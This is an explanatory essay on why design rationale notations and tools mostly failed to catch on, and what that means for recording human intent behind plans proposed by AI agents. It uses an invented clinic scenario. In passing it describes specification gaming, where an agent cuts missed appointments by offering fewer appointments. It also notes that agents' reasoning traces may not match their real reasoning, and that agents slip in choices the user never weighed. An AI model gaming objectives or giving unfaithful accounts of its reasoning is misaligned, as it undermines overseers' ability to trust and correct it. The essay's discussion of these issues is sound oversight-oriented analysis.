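# Why design rationale capture mostly failed, and what that means for recording the intent behind AI decisions

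## What is design rationale, and what is the intent behind an AI's plan?

Design rationale is the reasoning behind a design: the questions its makers faced, the answers they considered, and why they chose one and rejected the others. Engineers, architects, city planners and programmers all produce such reasoning, much of it in their heads or in conversation, and little of it survives in the product. Taking a machine apart can show how it works but rarely shows why it was designed that way, and a rejected feature leaves no trace unless somebody writes it down. Carroll and Rosson, in *Design Rationale as Theory*, list what nobody can learn from a finished computer system alone, including the needs that prompted it, the negotiations that shaped it and the reasons against features it does not have.

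In 1972, Horst Rittel, a theorist of design and planning, became the first to argue that designers should document this reasoning systematically. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, connect the argument to Rittel's view that design problems are open-ended and controversial. No objective test shows when designers have finished defining the problem, or which side of a disagreement is right. At some point people have to decide, and the decision is partly political, so nobody can reconstruct it from the facts alone.

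### The parts of a rationale

Teaching slides from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) give a small example. The *question* is which method a programmer should use to sort some data. The *options* are insertion sort, quicksort and bubble sort. The *criteria* are speed, memory use, and how much weight to give the worst case against the common one. The programmer picks insertion sort because the data arrive nearly sorted, and quicksort, in its simplest form, does badly on such data. A good record also keeps the *rejected alternatives*, quicksort and bubble sort, along with the argument against them.

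The claim that the data arrive nearly in order is an *assumption* and should have its own entry in the record. If the data later arrive shuffled, insertion sort becomes a slow choice for large files, even though the code hasn't changed. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026), a study of AI programs that write software, gives a formal version of this point, taken from Zave and Jackson (1997). A choice *a* meets a requirement *r* under a set of premises *P* if the behavior that *a* produces satisfies *r* whenever *P* holds. Without one of those premises, the same choice may fail the requirement. Some premises come from the task description, and others are conclusions that the AI program reached on its own while working.

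Researchers later devised notations, such as Questions, Options and Criteria, that give these parts fixed names and links. No notation produces a complete record, and Fischer and colleagues think designers should not aim for one, because recording all their reasoning would take too much effort away from designing.

### AI agents and the plans they propose

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out tasks in several steps using software tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users often give agents goals in ordinary language, and agents pursue them with tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, needing much less human help than earlier systems did. The line between agents and other AI systems is fuzzy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, requires, among other things, that a system can reliably make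 at least three tool calls on its own and accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.

An AI-proposed plan is a course of action that an AI drafts and a person accepts, edits or refuses. Many agents can draft one for approval before they start work. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical plan in programming as a long document of prose and sketched code that contains the agent's design decisions. The paper uses an invented user, Nikos, to show how people can miss these decisions. Nikos is building software to run an academic conference, and one line of the agent's plan hides reviewers' names from authors. He skims the plan and accepts it because that is easiest. He never notices that the agent has chosen single-blind review, in which reviewers still see who wrote each paper, or that there was a choice to make.

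In a simpler example, also invented, a clinic manager asks an AI agent to reduce missed appointments. The agent proposes sending text reminders 48 hours ahead, making no phone calls, and overbooking by 5%, which means booking about 105 patients for every 100 places in the expectation that some will not come. The manager approves the plan. Her own reason for dropping the calls is that she has no staff to make them. She never considered overbooking. She also knows that some of the clinic's patients have no mobile phone, but she did not mention it.

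### Rationale, intent, specification, log and explanation

People easily mistake one of these five things for another, partly because a single document can contain bits of several.

A *rationale* for the clinic's plan would set out the options for each item, the criteria, the assumptions and the reasons. Nobody has written one. The agent may have attached a one-sentence justification to each item, which is part of a rationale, but the manager's reason about staffing is missing because she never stated it.

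*Intent* is what a person wants a plan to achieve or avoid, and why, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The manager wants fewer missed appointments and cannot spare people for the telephone. Presumably she also wants patients without mobile phones to keep coming, although nothing has prompted her to say so. Intent can also be unfinished. In the four cases behind *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), engineers worked out what they wanted as they went, by revising specifications, building prototypes and interpreting failures. The agents could raise options and constraints but did not decide the intent. If someone asked the clinic manager about overbooking, she might well form a view on the spot, but it is harder to say whether her approval already expresses one.

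A *specification* is a statement of what a system or plan must do. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, separates three levels in machine learning: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. These can differ. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, use the term "specification gaming" for behavior that satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. They compare it to King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and then could not eat. The clinic's agent could satisfy the words of the request by offering fewer appointments, which would cut the number of missed ones.

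A specification may also contain much that no person specifically wanted. *Is This Code Mine?* (November 2026) examined student software projects. In six of them, AI agents committed every specification to the project's files. The students' prompts asking for a specification ranged from a single short clause ("you can write the spec") to detailed instructions that dictated its sections, with a median of 120 words. Some of these specifications therefore reflect a student's wishes and others reflect almost none, and a reader who has only the specification cannot tell which is which. In the clinic, the approved plan now serves as the specification, and overbooking has the same standing in it as everything else.

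*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines an *activity log* as a record of certain inputs to and outputs from an agent. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to keep all inputs and outputs by default: the user's prompts, the web pages and other material the model received, its reasoning traces (the text it generates while working through a task), its actions, and the time of each. The clinic's log would hold the manager's request, the plan, her approval and every text message sent. It would be long and exact, but it would not include the staffing shortage. Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Software Meaningful*, call such traces "detailed but semantically thin". In their example, an agent sends an email, and the list of tool calls looks the same whether the user approved it or the agent guessed from indirect hints that the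 user would want it sent. Reasoning traces may not fill this gap, because Ezell and colleagues caution that they do not always match the reasoning that led to the action.

An *after-the-fact explanation* is an answer that someone composes when the question comes up later, and it can be honest but wrong. Horner and Atwood, in *Design Rationale*, a 2006 conference paper, point out that designers who record their reasons outside the design process have lost the cues that would help them remember, and may have left by then. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, argues that people should capture intent at the moment of decision because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Suppose a new manager asks the agent next spring why the clinic makes no phone calls. The agent might answer that texts are cheaper, which is plausible and may be true, but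 is not why the old manager agreed.

Sorted this way, the facts of the example end up in quite different places.

| Fact | Rationale, if someone wrote one | Manager's intent | Specification | Activity log | After-the-fact explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim is fewer missed appointments | Yes, as the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably correct |
| Text reminders go out 48 hours ahead | Yes, with other timings and why they lost | Only the general aim | Yes | Yes | Could be a guess |
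| No phone calls, for lack of staff | Yes, both choice and reason | Yes | The choice only | The choice only | Correct if she answers; a guess if the agent does |
| 5% overbooking | The agent's stated reasons at most | None that she formed | Yes | Yes, with her approval | Could supply a reason she never had |
| Some patients have no mobile phone | Yes, as a challenge to an assumption | Known to her, unspoken | No | Not from anything she said | Only if someone thinks to ask |

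The last row needs a qualification. If the agent opened the patient files while drafting the plan, the log might contain a column of blank phone numbers, even though no person or program had treated them as a reason for anything. The premise that a text message reaches every patient would still have come from the agent.

### What the record is for, and who would read it

Horner and Atwood name three purposes for design rationale. *Reflection* helps designers think while they can still change the outcome. *Communication* explains the reasons to others, from colleagues in the same meeting to maintainers years later. *Analysis* lets outsiders study which decisions made the finished design succeed or fail. In the clinic, asking before approval how many patients cannot receive a text would have served reflection almost as well even if nobody had kept the answer.

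These purposes can conflict. Writing for strangers distracts people from the problem in front of them, and Horner and Atwood suggest that temporary media may suit reflection better than a permanent archive. Analysis is the most demanding purpose because it requires an accurate account of how the design came about. Even an accurate account has to be interpreted carefully, because a recorded decision may not have been the one that mattered. If waiting times at the clinic double, the cause may be a doctor's retirement that month, even though overbooking is the more obvious explanation.

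The most obvious readers of a record of an AI-proposed plan are the people who later have to change things. Storey tells of a student team that built software quickly with AI and got stuck in week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey calls part of this problem "intent debt", the absence of goals, constraints and rationale in any form that people or AI systems can consult. Suppose the clinic hires a receptionist next year. If the record reads "no calls, because no staff", the manager's successor can see that the reason no longer applies and bring the calls back. If it reads only "no calls", the rule looks like policy and will probably stay.

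Other AI agents need the record for much the same purpose. Storey warns that an agent without it may optimize for the wrong objective. The clinic's next agent, for example, might restore the calls too early or never if it has no record of the staffing problem. Meng and colleagues add that agents on long tasks often repeat work, and that a structured record of what they tried and found can serve as their memory between runs.

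Overseers, such as regulators or a clinic's own board, are concerned instead with whether a person with the authority to make a decision actually made it. The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), on managing the risks of agents, includes auditability, legibility and human oversight among its ten principles. But Meng and colleagues observe that people must use a record that the agent itself largely produced to determine what it did, why, and whether it had the right to do it.

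Investigators are the last to use the record and want the most information from it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents, recommends describing each step an agent took up to the harmful state. It also asks for extensive traces, including the agent's reasoning text, because manipulated input may exist only briefly and leave nothing behind. If a patient with no mobile phone misses a follow-up visit and falls seriously ill, investigators can establish from a log that no reminder reached that patient, but not that the manager knew some patients had no phone or that she would have objected if anyone had asked.

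This demand for complete traces is compatible with the advice of Fischer and colleagues against recording everything, because they objected to the effort it took designers, and software can keep a log without any effort from the clinic manager. But only she can supply her reasons. The Design Rationale Group (2010) at MIT, which worked on tools for capturing rationale, noted that writing reasons down typically benefits somebody other than the writer. Horner and Atwood asked why papers describing design rationale systems so outnumber papers describing successes. The remaining questions are why capture failed among people and whether the causes still hold when an AI does the drafting. The agent can list options and arguments in seconds, but the manager would still have to tell it that she has no one to make the calls.

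## What did design rationale systems ask people to record?

Most of the systems researchers built required designers to break their reasoning into short pieces of text, assign each piece a type from a fixed list, and connect the pieces with typed links. Researchers call this a semi-formal notation. The text is in ordinary language for people to read, but a computer can use the types and links to draw a map, for instance, or list every unanswered question. Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003) recall in *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking* that researchers in the 1980s expected the software to be so easy that design teams would enter their issues, options and decisions themselves during meetings.

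### IBIS and the versions that followed

The oldest of these notations, the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), goes back to *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (Kunz and Rittel, 1970). Despite its name, IBIS was a method that people could use with pen and paper. An *issue* is a question that people might dispute. A *position* is a proposed answer, and an *argument* is a reason for or against a position or another argument. The *resolution* is the decision about which position to accept. Links between issues record that one is more general than another, resembles it, replaces it, or follows from it in logic or in time.

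Rittel wanted his method to provoke debate. According to Dutoit, McCall and colleagues in *Rationale Management in Software Engineering*, he wanted controversial questions argued from many points of view and thought users could take part in design only if they could see what the designers were arguing about. He applied the method to planning and policy projects for the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities and the West German government.

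In the mid-1980s Jeff Conklin, a software researcher, came across Rittel's writings and adapted IBIS for software design. With Michael Begeman he built gIBIS (graphical IBIS), which showed the issues, positions and arguments as a network on the screen. The Electronic Labyrinth, an online guide to hypertext, lists the links in Rittel's own computer version of IBIS: responds-to, questions, supports, objects-to, specializes, generalizes, refers-to and replaces. A position responds to an issue, an argument supports or objects to a position, and a new issue can question any of them. In gIBIS the types mainly helped people see the structure, follow the links and add new material in the right place, and the computer did not reason about the content.

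Another version, itIBIS (the "it" stands for "indented text"), needed no special software. People typed an outline in an ordinary text editor and used indentation instead of links to show how entries were connected.

The AI agent's plan for the invented clinic fits this format easily. Suppose the manager had told a colleague why she was dropping the phone calls, and the colleague had typed up the conversation.

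- Issue: How should the clinic remind patients of their appointments?
  - Position: Send a text 48 hours ahead. (Accepted)
    - Argument for: Texts take no staff time.
  - Position: Telephone each patient. (Rejected)
    - Argument for: The caller can rebook the patient on the spot.
    - Argument against: The clinic has nobody to make the calls.
- Issue: Should the clinic overbook?
  - Position: Yes, by 5%. (Accepted)

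This record includes the staff shortage, but it lists no rival position to overbooking and no arguments about it, because nobody discussed it. A strict follower of Rittel would have left overbooking out, since Rittel called undisputed questions "trivial issues" and IBIS did not deal with them. The record still omits the patients without mobile phones. "Texts take no staff time" is a good argument for texting, but it is true whether or not the texts reach anyone.

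The original design may have had a better place for that problem. The abstract of the 1970 paper, as reproduced on the website of CogNexus, the institute where Conklin later worked, lists "questions of fact" among the system's elements, alongside topics and issues. One such question is how many patients have no mobile phone. A user who can record only issues, positions and arguments has to present that question as something to argue about or leave it out.

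Raymond McCall, a design theorist, criticized IBIS on similar grounds in 1979. Fischer and colleagues, including McCall, explain that IBIS could not show that the answer to one question depends on the answer to another, and that it ignored questions nobody debates, even when their answers affect the design. McCall's alternative, the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), treats every design question as an issue. Issue A *serves* issue B if the answer to A influences the answer to B, and A is a *subissue* of B if A serves B and the designer raised B first. These links replace Rittel's assortment of links. The result is roughly a tree whose root is one issue that stands for the whole project, except that two issues can share a subissue.

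For a kitchen, the root issue is what its design should be. The questions below it cover where to put the sink, the stove and the walls, as well as facts such as the size of the family. In an example from Dutoit and colleagues, a designer deciding how many stories a house should have might first ask how much land is available and whether any residents are elderly or disabled, since they may have trouble with stairs. PHI's central advice is to raise more subissues. An IBIS project typically had 30 to 50 issues, and a PHI project had 200 to 400.

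Someone using PHI at the clinic would look for questions that the choice of reminder depends on. "Can every patient receive a text?" is an obvious one, but they could still miss it. PHI's users also built collections of issues, answers and arguments that recur in one field, and left most of the issues for each new project to settle. If clinics had such a collection, it might well include the question about phones, because another clinic had already made the mistake.

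JANUS, a system for designing kitchens, used PHI but did more than draw the network. It had a work area where the designer arranged sinks, stoves and walls, and "critics", which were rules that the computer checked after each change. One rule was that the total distance between stove, sink and refrigerator should be under about 23 feet. If a layout broke this rule, the system showed a message, and clicking on it opened the stored arguments about the rule. Designers who disagreed with a rule of preference like this one could edit it, though Fischer and colleagues thought that standard building codes should stay fixed. Designers could therefore benefit from rationale that someone else had written, when it applied to their work, without first writing any themselves.

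### Questions, options and criteria

MacLean, Young and colleagues designed the notation in *Questions, Options, and Criteria* (QOC) for a different purpose, to help people reason about a design and the consequences of changing it, and to help the original designers communicate with those who maintain it later. A *question* in QOC always concerns a feature of the thing being designed, and the *options* are possible versions of that feature. In one of their examples, the question is how to display a scroll bar, and the options are to fix it permanently to the edge of the window or to hide it until the cursor passes over the edge.

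In QOC, a *criterion* is a property the designer wants, such as saving screen space. The designer links each option to each criterion with a positive or negative *assessment*. The hidden scroll bar would have a positive assessment for saving space and perhaps a negative one for being easy to find. *Arguments* can support or challenge any of these elements, though most concern assessments. *Decisions* mark the chosen options.

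The clinic's plan looks quite different in this form.

| Question | Option | Positive links | Negative links | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How should the clinic remind patients? | Text, 48 hours ahead | Fewer missed appointments; little staff time | None | Chosen |
| | Telephone call | Fewer missed appointments | Little staff time | Rejected |
| How many patients should it book for every 100 places? | 105 | Few empty places | Short waits | Chosen |
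| | 100 | Short waits | Few empty places | Rejected |

Writing out the criteria reveals a mismatch that the IBIS outline hid. The manager asked for fewer missed appointments, but that criterion does not appear beside overbooking, because booking five extra patients does not make anyone more likely to come. Overbooking fills empty places, a different aim that she never mentioned. She may share it, but a reader of the table can see that somebody should ask her.

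The table also misleadingly shows overbooking weighed against the alternative on two criteria. Nobody weighed it, and whoever filled in the table supplied the reasoning. The table still omits the missing phones, because no one thought to list "reaches every patient" as a criterion. Listing it would have required a plus or a minus beside text messages, and a careless person could have put a plus.

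QOC also has no place for some important questions. Dutoit and colleagues repeat an exchange in which software designers wonder whether a long queue is caused by people going through the basic steps or by people adding other services. The answer is not a feature of the design, so it cannot be an option. MacLean and colleagues acknowledged that the overlap with their method was weak here, and described the designers as building an ad hoc theory. In the clinic example, a similar question is "Why do patients miss appointments?" If the reason is that the morning bus arrives too late, neither texts nor phone calls will help much. IBIS can record this question as another issue.

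Others wrote software for QOC, though MacLean and colleagues did not. Explicit criteria let designers link each requirement to the features meant to satisfy it, then check for requirements with no linked feature. Compendium, a later program descended from gIBIS, came with node and link types for both IBIS and QOC. *From gIBIS to MEMETIC* (2006) adds that Compendium could import data people had already entered in other tools and generate documents from its own data, which reduced the typing somewhat.

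### Lee's decision language

Jintae Lee, at MIT, wanted the computer to do more with the record. *Sibyl* (Lee, 1990) describes a notation called the Decision Representation Language (DRL) and a program, SIBYL, that uses it. DRL's main parts are *decision problems*, *alternatives*, *goals* and *claims*, most of which have close counterparts in the other two notations.

| IBIS | QOC | DRL |
|---|---|---|
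| Issue | Question (features of the design only) | Decision problem |
| Position | Option | Alternative |
| No separate element | Criterion | Goal |
| Argument | Assessment or argument | Claim |
| Resolution | Decision | Claim that one alternative is the best |

DRL is unusual because its links are themselves claims. The link Achieves(*A*, *G*) is the claim that alternative *A* achieves goal *G*, and people can support it, deny it, or state what it presupposes. Because the support link is also a claim, a user can agree with two statements but deny that the first supports the second, which gIBIS could not express.

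Lee illustrates this with a group choosing a programming language for a system named Zeus. The manager, Jane, enters two alternatives, C and Common Lisp, and two goals: the language can implement Zeus, and it keeps development cost low. SIBYL displays a table with alternatives down the side and goals across the top, with every cell initially marked "unevaluated". Her colleague John clicks on a cell and adds a claim for or against the alternative. As claims accumulate, the cells change to high, medium or low, or to "unresolved" if a question remains open.

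Either the person in charge sets these values or SIBYL derives them. Suppose there are *n* goals, with importance *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and *p*ᵢ is the plausibility of the claim that alternative *A* achieves goal *i*. The plausibility that *A* is the best choice is then some function *f*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ; *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ). Lee left *f* open, so users could choose Bayesian probability or another method for combining uncertain evidence. They would have to enter extra numbers only if the method needed them.

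Lee planned four services for SIBYL, all still under construction in 1990. The first would track dependencies. For example, if the hardware could not run a certain window system, SIBYL would remove the goal of supporting it, provided a user had written a rule for this. The second would update the plausibility of claims when a claim they depended on became more or less plausible. The third would store several viewpoints on the same decision, such as different weights on the goals, and the fourth would search old decisions for ones with similar goals.

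All four rely on explicit goals, and Lee's main complaint about gIBIS was that it had none. One person might support Lisp because "there is CLOS", and another might support C because "C has C++". Both mean that their language has a system for handling objects, but the record does not show that the two claims address the same thing. If the group later decides that it does not need objects, a SIBYL user can delete the goal and the claims attached to it no longer count, whereas a gIBIS user has to search for those claims. At the clinic, hiring a receptionist would make saving staff time less important. With DRL, the manager could lower the weight of that one goal and see whether phone calls now ranked first.

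DRL is also the only one of the three with a link designed for assumptions like the one about phones. "Texts reduce missed appointments" *presupposes* "patients have mobile phones", and SIBYL had a menu command for adding this kind of link. Adding it would have taken the manager a few seconds, but she would have had to think of the assumption first.

Even with the extra detail, Lee and his colleague Kum-Yew Lai acknowledged, DRL records only reasoning about decisions. It does not cover, for example, how designers come up with alternatives. A team could get good ideas by asking how other programs display several screens of information, but that question is not a decision problem, because answering it decides nothing.

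### Claims about users

The notations above all record designers' arguments, but Carroll and Rosson's claims analysis starts from a *scenario*, a short story about someone using the product. The analyst picks out a *feature* that matters in the story and writes down its likely good and bad effects on the user. These pairs of effects are the *claims*. In Carroll and Rosson's view, the product embodies these claims, so a careful analyst can infer them from the product and its use even if nobody stated them in a meeting.

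For the clinic, a claim might be that overbooking lets more patients see a doctor on a normal day but leaves people waiting on a day when everyone comes. Writing a scenario could also reveal the assumption that patients can receive texts. If the patient in the scenario has only a landline, the analyst will see the problem as soon as the clinic sends the text. But the analyst could easily miss it by writing about a student with a mobile phone. So the result depends heavily on which patients the analyst imagines.

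Claims analysis has no network of links for software to update, so a computer can do less with it than with DRL. It is meant to help designers think about a design's psychological effects on users, and Dutoit and colleagues point out that it records little about how the designers themselves reasoned.

### The debate or the finished logic

Design rationale can be a record of what people said in meetings, in the order they said it, or the best case for each feature, worked out after the design is finished. The two can differ a good deal, because people change their minds, raise questions they never settle, and later find better reasons for their choices.

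MacLean and colleagues wanted to record the logical argument for a design. They held that IBIS captures only the history of a discussion, whereas QOC sets out the argument, and they saw building that argument as part of design work. Lee meant SIBYL to represent the actual deliberation, and thought the two kinds of record could complement each other. Dutoit and colleagues dispute the contrast between IBIS and QOC. They argue that people have used IBIS for both kinds of record, and that the collections of recurring issues built by PHI's users contain only the logic, not who thought of what or when. They are right that the notation doesn't determine which kind of record people make. Someone could also fill in a QOC table during a meeting, although having to supply criteria for every option would encourage them to add reasons that nobody had given.

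The tidy version is often better for a maintainer. A programmer who wants to change the scroll bar needs to know the trade-offs, and the order in which the team discovered them is mostly a distraction. But the tidy version can mislead somebody checking whether a person really made a decision. The clinic's QOC table lists two options and two criteria for overbooking, so the decision looks carefully considered. The IBIS outline, with its single bare position, is less informative about overbooking but more accurate about what happened.

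### Getting a record without asking for one

All of these notations rely on someone to type in the reasons, sort them and link them. By the early 1990s some researchers were looking for ways to spare designers this work. A trained specialist could do the recording for them, or software could try to sort the messages that team members sent each other in the course of their work.

Gruber and Russell (1995), in *Generative Design Rationale*, questioned what they called the "record and replay" approach, in which designers write down their reasons and later readers look them up. They examined the information people use when they explain designs, and concluded that structured note-taking "may be inadequate to the task". They argued that any notation fixes in advance what counts as relevant, and that later readers will have questions no collection of notes can answer. They also presented evidence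 that designers can often work out the reasons for an old design from other data. So they proposed keeping the engineering data and models, and generating an explanation when someone asks for one.

Suppose a mechanic wants to know why a bracket is 8 mm thick. If the company has kept a model of the loads on it, software can calculate that a 6 mm bracket would bend, which gives the mechanic a useful answer that no designer had to write down. The actual reason may have been different, perhaps that the supplier only had 8 mm plate that week. But the calculation is more useful than the history for deciding whether to make the next bracket thinner.

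At the clinic, this method would do better than IBIS or QOC in one respect, because the patient files would show how many people have no mobile number even if nobody had raised the subject. But there is no model of the clinic, comparable to the load calculation, that could show whether the manager dropped the calls for lack of staff or to save money.

In the late 1990s, Karen Myers and colleagues at the research institute SRI International built the Rationale Construction Framework, an experimental system that kept a detailed history of what engineers did in a commercial computer-aided design (CAD) program. It compared this history with a library of typical patterns in design work, which the researchers called design metaphors, and used the matches to explain some of the steps. For example, if an engineer working on a robot arm replaces the motor three times, each time with a lighter one,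 software of this kind could infer that she is trying to save weight.

The engineer does no extra work, and Dutoit and colleagues count the capture of rationale from CAD use among the less intrusive methods. But the software can only infer her reasons from her actions. If she rejects a motor in her head because the last one from that manufacturer burned out, the software has nothing to record. Detailed mechanical design at least produces a long series of visible changes, each of which is some evidence of what the engineer wants. The clinic manager made no changes to the agent's plan, so software monitoring her would have had only a single click to interpret.

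## What happened when the systems were tried?

A rationale system can fail because people write nothing in it, or because they write a great deal that helps nobody. Researchers can find out whether a team keeps using a notation by watching the team for a year. To find out whether the team's record is useful, they have to give it to an outsider with a problem to solve and see whether it helps.

Researchers built many design rationale systems but produced rather little evidence about how well they worked. *Design Rationale: Researching Under Uncertainty* (Burge, 2008) surveyed 56 approaches and found no evaluation described for nearly half of them. Burge had built a rationale system herself and hoped the field would do better, but she thought it was still unclear, after more than thirty years, how useful rationale might be or whether it would be worth the effort of collecting it.

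Buckingham Shum and Hammond had reached a similar view in a 1994 review. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues recall in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (2005) that the review found comparatively weak evidence that the systems were usable or useful, given how much effort went into developing them. Several members of this group had helped create gIBIS and QOC, so they had reason to remember the evidence as stronger than it was.

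### Who took them up

*Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (Yakemovic and Conklin, 1990) describes a well-known early trial at NCR, a computer manufacturer, where a development team kept its design discussions in IBIS form. The team benefited from the record but had little success persuading other groups to start one, and it rewrote its minutes as ordinary prose for readers outside the team. The types and links in IBIS were supposed to make a discussion easier to follow, so it is a bad sign that somebody had to spend time removing them for outsiders.

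Limited success in industry encouraged Conklin and his colleagues to launch a commercial program, QuestMap, in the early 1990s. It combined IBIS maps with software for group work. Buckingham Shum and colleagues know of a few organizations that used it heavily for a long time, but it did not sell well enough to survive. Bracewell and Wallace (2003), in *A Tool for Capturing Design Rationale*, thought QuestMap was the last commercial program of its type and that its development had stopped. They searched the proceedings of five engineering design conferences and found three citations of Kunz and Rittel's work on IBIS. Most researchers seemed to have concluded that IBIS was a nice idea that didn't work in practice.

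One study shows on a small scale how a notation can disappear. Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997), in *Assessing the Usability and Efficiency of Design Rationale*, taught QOC to about twelve software designers from one company. The twenty-minute lesson used the example of designing shelves for a house, with criteria such as easy reach and safety for children who climb. The designers then spent fifteen minutes applying QOC to a problem from their own field, a safety device for a gas jet.

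Eight months later, Sutcliffe and Ryan heard back from seven of the designers. None had used QOC since the seminar, and none expected to use it again. Five said they had had no opportunity, and two thought it unsuitable for their work. Most of that work consisted of adding features to existing software or producing new versions of it, for which they reused the old design. Nearly all of them used some other design notation, so they were not against methods in general. But their managers had done nothing to encourage the use of QOC, and few professionals would change their habits after 35 minutes of exposure without such encouragement. The study is therefore better evidence that a notation does not spread without support than that it would fail to spread even with support.

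### Rolls-Royce

The makers of a rationale system at Rolls-Royce did have help. Researchers at Cambridge had been studying engineering designers since the early 1990s and had seen them forget earlier arguments and repeat steps. In interviews and workshops, designers at Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, another aerospace company, asked for a way to capture rationale without disrupting their work. Rolls-Royce already wrote a long report on each design and compiled a loosely organized paper folder at the end of the project.

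Bracewell and Wallace decided to try IBIS again despite its reputation, because they suspected the software was at fault. QuestMap showed each entry as an icon with one short line of text, and users had to double-click to read the rest. Designers therefore had to summarize every issue, answer and argument in five or six words, which Bracewell and Wallace considered an "intolerable burden". Users also could not print a complete copy for a report, because most of the text was hidden behind the icons.

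Bracewell and Wallace's own program, DRed (short for Design Rationale editor), used boxes that expanded to fit the designer's text. Colored graphics showed each box's current status and whether it held an issue, an answer or an argument. Designers could add sketches and pictures from other programs and paste the finished chart into a report. They tested the idea by redrawing old reports as charts, which people on the project found easier and quicker to understand than the originals.

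Some of the obstacles were administrative and had nothing to do with reasoning. Both companies had outsourced their computing, so installing an experimental program on a designer's networked computer would have required a long and very expensive process with the contractor. The first users had to work on separate, unconnected machines until Bracewell found that DRed could run from a CD or a network folder, which let the designers return to their own desks. Six designers at Rolls-Royce and one at BAE Systems used it in their daily work and sent suggestions, and seven new releases followed in eight months.

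Early take-up was modest. Burge reports that Rolls-Royce had trained 54 people, of whom 32 returned a questionnaire, and 12 of those had used DRed. That is 38% of respondents, or 22% of those trained if no non-respondents had used it. *DRed and Design Folders* (Bracewell, Ahmed and Wallace, 2004) nevertheless described designers as "surprisingly willing to use it". That description was reasonable by the standards of the field, since Sutcliffe and Ryan's figure was zero out of seven.

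According to *Colouring the path to design success*, an article in the trade magazine Eureka, Rolls-Royce then rolled DRed out to 600 designers at sites in Britain, Germany and Canada, gave them a two-and-a-half-hour course, and made it mandatory for all design reviews. Burge writes that it was mandatory for only some. University of Cambridge's *DRed*, an account of the project up to 2013, adds that the company's manual for designing the Trent XWB, a new aircraft engine, recommended DRed for 19 of 33 steps. By then about 14,500 engineers had access to it, and more than 1,000 graduate trainees had gone through a program that taught it.

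Cambridge wrote this account for a national assessment of the impact of university research, so it had a strong interest in making the project look successful. The larger numbers also don't measure whether engineers used the program or found it useful. An engineer with access to the program may never open it, and one who fills in a chart because a review requires it may consider the chart a waste of time.

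The use of DRed in accident investigations is more persuasive. After it helped with an incident in 2004, an 80-person department at Rolls-Royce made it the standard tool for this work. In January 2008, a British Airways Boeing 777 crash-landed at Heathrow because its engines had not responded when it needed more power on its final approach. At first, the cause could have been in the engines, the airframe, the maintenance, the controls or the crew's handling of the aircraft. Over a year, engineers built a large network of DRed charts and displayed printouts at meetings, where people from several organizations proposed causes and ruled them out. They ended up with a single testable hypothesis.

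Investigators used DRed again in 2010, when an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart after takeoff from Singapore. The chief engineer said his team used it in the first weeks to explore how the failure might have happened and to record the evidence. They later used it to evaluate the redesign.

IBIS fits this work well. "Why did the engines not respond?" is an issue, each possible cause is a position, and the test results are arguments. The people who draw the chart need it at their next meeting, so its usefulness doesn't depend on a stranger reading it years later. Cambridge says that DRed began as a tool for capturing design rationale and broadened into one for "problem management". DRed is therefore a success for IBIS, but only partly a success for the idea of recording reasons for later designers.

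Rolls-Royce differed from the company with the gas jet in three other ways. Its Chief Designer publicly supported DRed, and the researchers spent years working with its intended users. The charts also reduced the need for written reports, so they partly replaced work the designers already had to do, whereas Sutcliffe and Ryan's designers would have been taking on extra work.

### Paying someone else to do it

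Compendium, the successor to QuestMap, got around the designers' reluctance differently. In a typical session, a trained facilitator draws the map on a shared screen while everyone else talks, so the participants can see whether the facilitator has understood them and object if not. Buckingham Shum and colleagues want the mapping to help during the meeting itself, by letting people understand each other better and know that the others have heard them. They reject the idea that a designer will enter good rationale because it might someday help a stranger.

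The method grew out of several years of trials at the American telephone company Bell Atlantic, which needed a way for teams in different departments to organize and reuse project information. *Supporting Collaborative Analysis and Design with Hypertext Functionality* attributes its success there to a combination of software, facilitation and a structured set of questions. A template of standard questions helps beginners, who otherwise have to decide from scratch what to ask. People also used Compendium outside business. *From gIBIS to MEMETIC* includes part of a map that a group built over several meetings, some in person and some online, during a large NASA field trial for Mars exploration.

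Bracewell and Wallace thought IBIS had rarely worked in industry, but even they allowed that facilitated meetings might be an exception. However, most of the people who reported these successes had developed the method themselves. It is also hard to tell how much the software contributed, since a good facilitator with a whiteboard might have achieved nearly as much. Capture still takes work, some of which shifts from the designers to a facilitator the organization has to train. And the facilitator records only what people say in meetings, so a reason that occurs to a designer working alone still goes unrecorded.

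### What the notations did to the discussion

The 1994 review by Buckingham Shum and Hammond includes cases in which the notation distracted designers from the problem they were trying to solve. The gas jet seminar illustrates how this happens. Sutcliffe and Ryan recorded the discussion and sorted what people said by topic. The largest share, 31%, was about QOC itself. Requirements such as safety, cost and reliability took up 29%, and alternative designs 24%.

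Much of the confusion was about how to classify things. The designers argued over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion, and felt they had to phrase every criterion positively. One wanted to say that a year of software work might not be worthwhile for a contract of that size, but the group could not find a way to express this and settled for two criteria, low product cost and low development cost. The diagram therefore left out a condition that might change, since a bigger contract would justify the work.

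Afterwards, six designers rated QOC and their diagram on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave QOC an average of 5 for being easy to learn, but gave the diagram only 2.2 for including the relevant options and criteria. Their main options were hardware, software and a mixture of the two, and they called the mixture "a bit of a cop out".

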